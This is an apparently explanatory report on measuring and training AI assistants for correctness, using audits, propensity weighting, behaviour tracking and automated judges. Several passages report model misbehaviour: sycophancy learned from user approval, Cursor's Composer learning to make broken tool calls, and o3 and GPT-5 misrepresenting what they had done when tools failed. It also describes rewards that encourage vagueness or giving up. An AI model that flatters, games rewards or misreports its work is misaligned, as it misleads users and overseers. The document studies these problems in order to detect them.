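Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. Users rate 2% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and every rating is accurate.

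| | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 2% | 16 positive | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong | 200 | 10% | 20 negative | 10 | 200 |

A company that counted ratings without weighting them would estimate an accuracy of 16 / 36, or 44%. The weighted totals give the true figure of 80%.

The estimate is imprecise because the log is small. The number of positive ratings would normally vary by about four in either direction by chance, and each positive rating counts for 50 answers. A larger log makes the estimate more precise, but it does not supply the weights.

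The company cannot learn the weights from the ratings alone. The log contains 16 positive ratings, 20 negative ones and 964 unrated answers. It would look the same if 400 answers were correct and users rated 4% of those and 3.3% of the 600 wrong ones. Any accuracy from 1.6% to 98% would fit some pair of rating rates. The weighted totals must add up to 1,000, so the company could calculate one rate from the other, but it would need an audit or some other source to get the first.

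#### An assumption in place of known propensities

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate the propensities from the log by adding an assumption. In their main example, a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to copy. A user who seldom copies anything may therefore have liked a response they didn't copy.

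The assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user is inclined to act is independent of whether they like the response. If p is the chance that the user likes it and t is the chance that they are inclined to copy, the chance of a copy is then p × t. Among responses without a copy, the share that the user liked is

p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Two small neural networks estimate p and t from the text of the prompt and response. The training program uses this formula to count each uncopied response as partly "liked" and partly "disliked", then updates both networks and repeats. A simpler method would count every uncopied response as disliked.

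The difficulty is that the log depends only on the product of p and t. Different values can lead to the same number of copies but very different labels:

| Chance of liking the response (p) | Chance of being inclined to copy (t) | Responses copied | Uncopied responses that the user liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues prove that their training goal is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for these groups are correct. This condition is hard to meet, because finding the true probabilities was the original problem. The independence assumption is also doubtful for complaints, since noticing an error can prompt a person to act.

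In experiments, the researchers took three public datasets with known preference labels and hid some of the positive labels to imitate users who do not react. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained:

| Dataset | Unlabelled counted as disliked | Best alternative method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
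| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The new method was the most accurate on all three, and counting silence as dislike did much worse than most alternatives. But the experiments used simulated user behaviour, so they do not show whether real users satisfy the assumption. The method also treats every copied response as one the user liked, whether or not it was correct.

### Mouse and eye movements

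A company can also record behaviour that users do not intend as feedback. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse and eye movements of online workers, 59 of whom remained in the final dataset. The workers asked assistants about topics they had heard of but did not know well. Software recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking about ten times a second. In roughly half the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred.

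Models that saw only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%, compared with 63% for mouse without gaze and 61% for gaze without mouse. Useful clues included how long a worker spent on an answer and how far they read. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because workers had to scroll through them.

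Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Adding mouse data increased the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze as well reduced it to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. The researchers attribute this to a difference in training, since only the predictions came with a level of confidence.

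These results show which answers people preferred when they were unfamiliar with the topic, and the answers seldom contained errors that such people would notice. The method is also harder to use than an ordinary reward model. It can't judge an answer without a person's mouse movements, so the company has to show new answers to users in every round of training.

The workers had agreed to the tracking, and the researchers did not record video. They warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Webcam tracking would be hard to justify for a gain from 63% to 64% in predicting preferences.

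### Corrections at each stage of a search

In their NExT-Search proposal, Dai and colleagues call the option to correct individual stages of an AI search *User Debug Mode*.

In the paper's example, a user is planning a trip to a conference in Padua. The system first divides the request into smaller questions, such as ones about dates, flights and hotels. The user can add a missing question about registration or delete one about sightseeing. In the next stage, they can remove outdated pages or restrict the search to the conference's own website. Finally, they can correct the wrong dates and venue in the answer. After each edit, the system repeats the later stages. The company can also save the original and edited versions as a training pair.

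Such corrections take effort, and Sharma and colleagues' interviews suggest that many people would skip them. Dai and colleagues propose a marketplace where users could sell reusable search corrections to others.

*Shadow User Mode* is a proposal for people who prefer not to edit anything. A software agent learns a person's preferences from their profile and past searches, then suggests edits for them to confirm. Over time, users could let the agent make more edits without asking. This could help with matters of taste, such as whether someone prefers a cheap hotel or a central one. But past searches would not reveal the correct conference dates. The agent would have to look those up, so the useful information would come from the conference website instead of the user's behaviour.

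Dai and colleagues propose these ideas but have not tested them. They acknowledge that detailed user profiles raise privacy concerns and suggest keeping some of the learning on users' own devices.

### Better feedback forms

A simpler change is to improve the form that opens when users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also collected assessments from 24 eBay employees and tested a new form with 13 eBay users.

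Researchers recommend placing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, visible without opening a menu. Users should be able to send a thumbs-down alone or add details by choosing from six to eight common problems and writing a comment. The form should name the feature or answer it concerns, because participants disagreed about what a thumbs-down applied to. The wording also matters because some evaluators found it hard to distinguish "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and a company that wants to find factual errors needs users to tell the two apart.

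The extra detail could help training, since both models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment fixed more errors when the feedback was more specific. But a new form also changes who reacts. In the propensity example, suppose a more prominent button leads users to rate 20% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Negative ratings would double to 40, and the unweighted estimate of accuracy would fall from 44% to 29%, even though the answers were no worse. The company would need new weights after every such change.

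Feedback forms can also collect more than users expect. Many participants assumed that a thumbs-down would include the relevant part of their conversation, but only two mentioned that the company might attach other data, such as their location or purchase history. Some products showed a privacy notice only after users pressed the thumb, when the company might already have received their vote. Frik and colleagues recommend a short notice next to the submit button, with a link to an explanation of who can see the feedback and how the company will use it.

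The study measured how people understood and used the form, not whether the form produced more feedback or better answers. eBay funded the academics and employed the other two authors, but the academics ran the user tests.

### Errors that users never notice

Suppose a user believes an answer saying that the pharmacy closes at eight, then asks for a pasta recipe. Their next message contains no complaint to learn from. If they press thumbs-up, propensity weighting with the figures above would count that rating as 50 correct answers. Their mouse movements could show that they read the whole answer, and they would have no reason to edit the search or report a problem. The identical-logs argument still applies, however much behaviour the company records.

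A user who discovers an error can still help others who missed it. A customer who finds the pharmacy closed at half past six may return to the assistant and say so. If the company confirms the correction and trains on it, later users can get the right time. This requires someone to discover the error, connect it with the assistant's answer and bother to report it.

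## Measuring correctness independently and training on it

A company that wants to know how often its answers are right has to check some of them. Usage figures can't replace this check, because someone who gets a poor answer may ask again or read further, which raises usage.

### When bad answers increase usage

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known example, an experiment in which a bug gave users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the ordinary results were so poor. Bing's executives wanted more queries and revenue, so a team that judged the experiment by those figures would have kept the bug.

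To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries can change only through sessions per user or queries per session. A fall in queries per session is ambiguous, because people may have found the answer sooner or given up. The researchers therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Suppose poor results lead people to search 2.3 times per session instead of 2, but to have 9.6 sessions a month instead of 10. Total queries rise by about 10% even though the results are worse, while sessions per user fall by 4%.

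A longer test narrows the margin of error for most measures but barely does so for sessions per user, because the differences between users grow faster than the average. To measure it more precisely, the company has to include more users. Harm can also outlast the test. After another bug gave people a very bad experience, their use of Bing had not fully recovered three months later.

Quick tests can also mislead. If two versions are identical, the difference measured on the first day of a three-week test has a 67% chance of falling outside the final margin of error. Faulty recording can also make a change look successful. In one Bing experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly and recorded clicks went up, but only because browsers had more time to send the record of each click.

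Return visits are a better guide than queries, but they still depend on what users notice.

### Auditing silent sessions

An *audit* checks a random sample of sessions for correctness without relying on the user's reaction. A basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw silent sessions at random from the traffic of each version.
2. Hide the version and everything the user did after the answer, so that neither influences the auditor.
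3. Check the answer against a source outside the conversation. For the pharmacy question, the auditor could telephone the shop. For a program, they could run it on new inputs, and for a booking, look in the airline's system.
4. Record the type of question and whether the answer was correct, wrong or impossible to check.

Auditing a few sessions can provide information about correctness that is missing from even a huge log. In the earlier example, World A and World B produced identical logs, but 73% of silent sessions had a correct answer in World A and 42% did in World B. An auditor who checked 20 random silent sessions and chose World A if at least 12 answers were correct, and World B otherwise, would be right more than nine times in ten.

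To estimate accuracy across all sessions, the company also needs to audit some sessions in which users reacted. The total should include answers that nobody could check. If 75% of audited answers are correct, 15% are wrong and 10% are impossible to check, accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

Measuring accuracy separately for each type of question keeps a change in the audience from looking like a change in accuracy. In the earlier retention example, average accuracy rose only because people with hard questions left. The separate figures would have stayed constant, and so would an average weighted by the original mix of questions. Rare types need extra audits. If hard questions make up a tenth of 1,090 audits, the estimate of their accuracy has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

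The sample has to be random because how reliable a check appears depends on which cases it covers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested an automatic scorer on models' answers to questions about invented cities, films and scientists. On neutrally worded questions, when the scorer flagged an answer as an unsupported claim, a second model agreed 67% of the time on hard cases and 96% of the time on a representative sample. Complaints are also a biased source of test cases because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a test of hallucinations in cases flagged by users, which can show whether known errors recur.

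### How many sessions to check

Suppose the old version is correct 80% of the time and the company wants to detect a fall to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The number of audits needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

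The company can reduce this number by running both versions on the same prompts. Both tend to succeed on easy prompts and fail on hard ones, so comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes some of the random variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired design and gives a formula for it. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results.

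| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Audits per version, different prompts | Audits per version, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 290 | 150 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 550 |
| 78% | 6,500 | 3,250 |
| 79% | 25,600 | 12,800 |

A paired test works best for the first answer in a conversation. The user's later messages were replies to the old version and might have been different if the new version had answered.

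The number of audits needed depends on the size of the change and hardly at all on traffic, so a service with a billion sessions a day needs no more audits than one with a million. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes the same point about checking whether a provider runs the model it promised. Its formula also applies to rare, serious errors. If 1% of sessions contain such an error and auditors always recognise it, about 300 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If auditors recognise only half of these errors, the company needs about 600 audits.

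### Combining audits with the log

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine sources like an audit, which measures correctness in a few sessions, and a proxy, which covers every session but may be biased. The method takes the proxy's average over the whole log and subtracts the proxy's average error in the audited sample.

Suppose a proxy based on user behaviour records 92% of 100,000 sessions as successes. The company audits 500 sessions at random and finds the following:

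| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy records success | 380 | 80 | 460 |
| Proxy records failure | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

The proxy wrongly records success in 16% of the audits and wrongly records failure in 2%, so it is 14 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is

92% − 16% + 2% = 78%

The margin of error comes from two sources, the audits and the log:

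1.96 × √(0.1604 / 500 + 0.0736 / 100,000) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Here 0.1604 is the variance of the proxy's error and 0.0736 is the variance of the proxy itself. The second term is already tiny, so only more audits or a better proxy, not a larger log, would make the estimate much more precise.

The audits alone give 78%, with a margin of 3.6 points. Adding a hundred thousand sessions of user behaviour therefore narrows the margin by only a tenth of a point. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this slightly by tuning the proxy's weight. Here the best weight is about 0.57, which reduces the margin to 3.4 points.

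*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the share of human checks a proxy saves when comparing two systems. The share is roughly the square of the proxy's correlation with the human judgements, calculated on the differences between the two systems' scores. A similar rule applies when estimating a single average. The proxy above has a correlation of 0.38 with correctness, so it would save about 14% of audits (0.38² ≈ 0.14), and about 430 audits with it would be as informative as 500 without it.

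### Errors of automated judges

Having a language model judge the answers is much cheaper than paying people to do it. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors in answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic. People who checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did. A single human check is therefore not always more accurate than the model's, and it can be worth checking disputed answers a second time.

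Automated judges have their own systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for answers in a certain position, and gaps in knowledge. It reports that most evaluation systems treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb.

High agreement with people does not rule out a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its average score can still be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. They also prove that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, using it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were usually smaller.

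A company can correct a judge's average if it knows two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

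A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% gives a raw score of 54% to a model that is right 40% of the time, and 72% to one that is right 70% of the time. The formula recovers the true figures, but the two error rates have to come from human checks, which might be more useful for measuring accuracy directly. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, direct human evaluation gave more precise results than any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, using the judge was the better choice.

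#### Measuring the judge's errors again for each version

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when a model's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That would let a company measure the error rates once and use them for many versions. This is risky because the error rates can change between versions, as in the next, invented example. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both versions, but the new version writes more convincing errors.

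| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30% | 50% |
| Judge's raw score | 78% | 80% |
| Score corrected with the old version's error rates | 80% | 83% |

The new version is five points worse but appears three points better after the correction. Fiedler (2026) reports a similar real case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler measured the quality of a judge as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one biology comparison, using shared error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

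Training on user approval can make a model's errors more convincing, so a company that trains this way should especially expect a judge's error rates to change. The company should audit a fresh sample of answers from every version of the model.

### Training on correctness

A company can also use checks of correctness as rewards. These checks can come from several sources, and most products would need more than one. The last two rows of the table concern how the company collects and scores the data.

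| Method | Main cost | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checkers | Writing tests and keeping sources current | Code, calculations, facts with a reliable source | Some wrong answers pass |
| Delayed outcomes | Waiting, and access to other systems | Edits, bookings, payments | Some errors never surface, and others have unrelated causes |
| Expert labels | Specialists' time | Tasks that experts can judge | Samples are small and experts differ |
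| User signals | Little beyond existing logs | Style and taste | Users reward errors they like |
| Scoring evasions as failures | Recording every attempt | Every task a user requests | The model may guess instead of admitting failure |
| Random slower answers | Computing and users' time | Questions that benefit from more work | The benefit is invisible unless someone checks the answers |

#### Checkers and delayed outcomes

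A checker rewards an answer for passing a test, such as running correctly or matching a cited source, so it also rewards bad answers that the test misses. For example, Wen and colleagues used only the two simplest tests, and Bao and colleagues did not check for the customer's permission. The company should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the model before release.

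Fact checkers can also encourage vagueness, because an answer with fewer claims offers fewer chances to be wrong. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which gives detailed results from OpenAI's factual audit, also counts correct claims:

| Model | Responses with a major factual error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (fast) | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main (fast) | 11.6% | 5.9 |
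| o3 (reasoning) | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking (reasoning) | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI made reducing factual errors a focus of GPT-5's training, and both new models made far fewer serious errors than their predecessors, but also slightly fewer correct claims. The drop in correct claims is too small to explain the reduction in errors, but a company that rewarded only the absence of errors could cause a much larger drop. Leaving out answers with no checkable claims would make the problem worse, for the same reason that discarding broken tool calls taught Cursor's Composer to make them.

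Checking outcomes after a session can reveal errors that were invisible during it. A company could look up every booking the next day or see whether a programmer's later tests pass. Cursor uses a simple check of this type when it measures whether edits remain in the code, but unlike a check on every booking, this depends on someone finding the fault.

The main difficulty is that outcomes can take much longer to arrive than new model versions. At Cursor's reported pace of five hours per cycle, a company would produce about 144 newer versions before a monthly invoice check revealed an error. Direct updates work best with the current model's own actions, so old outcomes are more useful for training a reward model to recognise similar mistakes. The company can also add them to its release tests.

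#### Expert labels and user signals

Experts can judge some answers that no program can check, such as a treatment plan or a legal argument. If each check takes ten minutes, auditing 1,090 answers from each of two versions takes about 360 hours. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions for European executives, relies on human evaluation and reports that a different group of evaluators would give different scores, and that testing newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. A company can reduce the first problem by having new experts regrade some old answers to check whether the standard has changed. It should also keep the answers it uses to measure accuracy separate from those it uses for training.

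User signals are still useful for questions of style, such as whether an answer is too long. A low weight does not make them harmless, since helpfulness fell in the Meta AI experiment even with the lower weight on hearts. How low the weight has to be depends on the quality of the correctness check. Suppose the reward is

reward = result of the check + w × user approval

The check gives 1 or 0, and user approval ranges from 0 to 1. With a perfect check, a correct answer that nobody likes gets a higher reward than a wrong answer that everyone likes as long as w is below 1. With an imperfect judge, the average score difference between a correct answer and a wrong one shrinks to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and w has to be below that difference. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the limit is 0.6. For the judge in Fiedler's study that scored 0.09 on this measure, the limit is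 0.09.

A safer design uses user approval only to choose between answers that have passed the same correctness check. If two answers both give the pharmacy's correct closing time, users can decide whether they prefer the shorter one. Training then doesn't reward a wrong answer for being pleasant unless the check misses the error.

The company can also score unwanted traits directly. After the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI graded GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the grades in its training reward. On prepared prompts, the fast GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, a random sample of responses showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying ones. Random sampling can catch flattery that users enjoy and therefore seldom complain about.

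#### Failed and evaded tasks

To avoid the problems Cursor had with Composer, a company has to count broken tool calls, unfinished answers and unnecessary questions as failures. But if an honest "I can't do this" scored the same as a wrong answer, guessing would never lower the model's score.

A small penalty for honest admissions solves this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer or a broken call earns −1, and an admission of failure earns −0.5. With a probability p of success, an attempt earns on average

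p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is better than −0.5 when p is above 25%, so a model with a 70% chance of success should try the task, while one with a 20% chance should admit that it probably cannot do it.

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The table below gives the results for two small OpenAI models without web access. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

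| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average score with the rewards above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.52 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.30 |

A company that counted only correct answers would prefer o4-mini, which was wrong almost three times as often.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on tasks it had made partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling a tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. OpenAI then measured how often its models misrepresented what they had done or seen. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 thinking when browsing tools were broken, 47% and 17% on coding tasks, and 87% and 9% on questions about charts with the images removed. OpenAI could safely reward an admission on the training tasks because it knew in advance that they had obstacles. Developers usually don't know this about a live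 request, and a general reward for giving up could teach the model to abandon tasks it could have completed. On a separate test of when to decline, GPT-5 thinking recognised only 53% of the questions it should not have answered, up from 44% for o3.

#### Slower answers at random

A company can stop training from eliminating slow answers by giving a small random share of requests more time. In the earlier example of repeated training, the assistant looked up three closing times in 10,000 sessions after five rounds. If 2% of requests were given more time, it would still look up about 200.

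If fast answers are right 70% of the time and slow ones 90%, auditing about 60 of each is enough to detect the difference. The company has to judge the experiment by these audits and not by the log, because impatient users can make slow answers look worse there.

If exploration makes 2% of a million daily requests take 27 seconds longer, users spend an extra 150 hours a day waiting. The company can avoid much of this delay by generating the slow answer in the background after the user has received the fast one. It can then compare the two answers for accuracy, but it still needs a live test to find out how many people will wait.

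OpenAI's factual audit suggests that the benefit of extra time can be large. The slower model, GPT-5 thinking, made major errors in fewer than half as many responses as the faster GPT-5 main. These are different models, so extra time may not explain the whole gap.

### Tasks that no checker covers

Some answers can't be judged with confidence by a checker or an expert because there is no clear standard to apply. Nobody can look up whether a person should leave a job or forgive a friend, and later events show only what happened after the choice that person made. Users can judge whether such advice was kind, but they can't reliably judge whether it was good for them.

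Parts of these answers can often be checked. Advice about leaving a job, for example, may include a notice period, a tax rule or a claim about unemployment benefits. The company can reward accuracy on those points and have experts look for harmful advice in the rest. If it can't reliably rank the remaining answers, it can give them all the same reward so that training doesn't favor any of them. Training on other tasks can still change how the model answers these questions, so the company also needs to review uncheckable answers before release.

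### A release checklist

The company should decide before testing which results will stop a release. Otherwise it may let good usage figures override poor results, much as OpenAI relied on favourable A/B tests when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Audits should continue after release, since Anthropic's standard tests did not initially reproduce the decline in Claude Code's quality.

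| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Audit random silent sessions from the old and new versions | Complaints fall while errors rise |
| Report accuracy by question type, with a fixed mix of questions | The average rises only because people with hard questions have left |
| Measure the judge's errors again on the new version | The judge accepts more wrong answers than before |
| Run tests that the company has never used as rewards | The training score rises but accuracy on new tests does not |
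| Count broken calls, unfinished answers and unnecessary questions | The success rate rises because the model attempts fewer tasks |
| Count correct claims as well as errors | Answers become vaguer instead of more accurate |
| Compare fast answers with a random sample of slower ones | The model has stopped doing checks that would improve its answers |
| Follow up edits, bookings and return visits weeks later | Faults appear after the user's session has ended |
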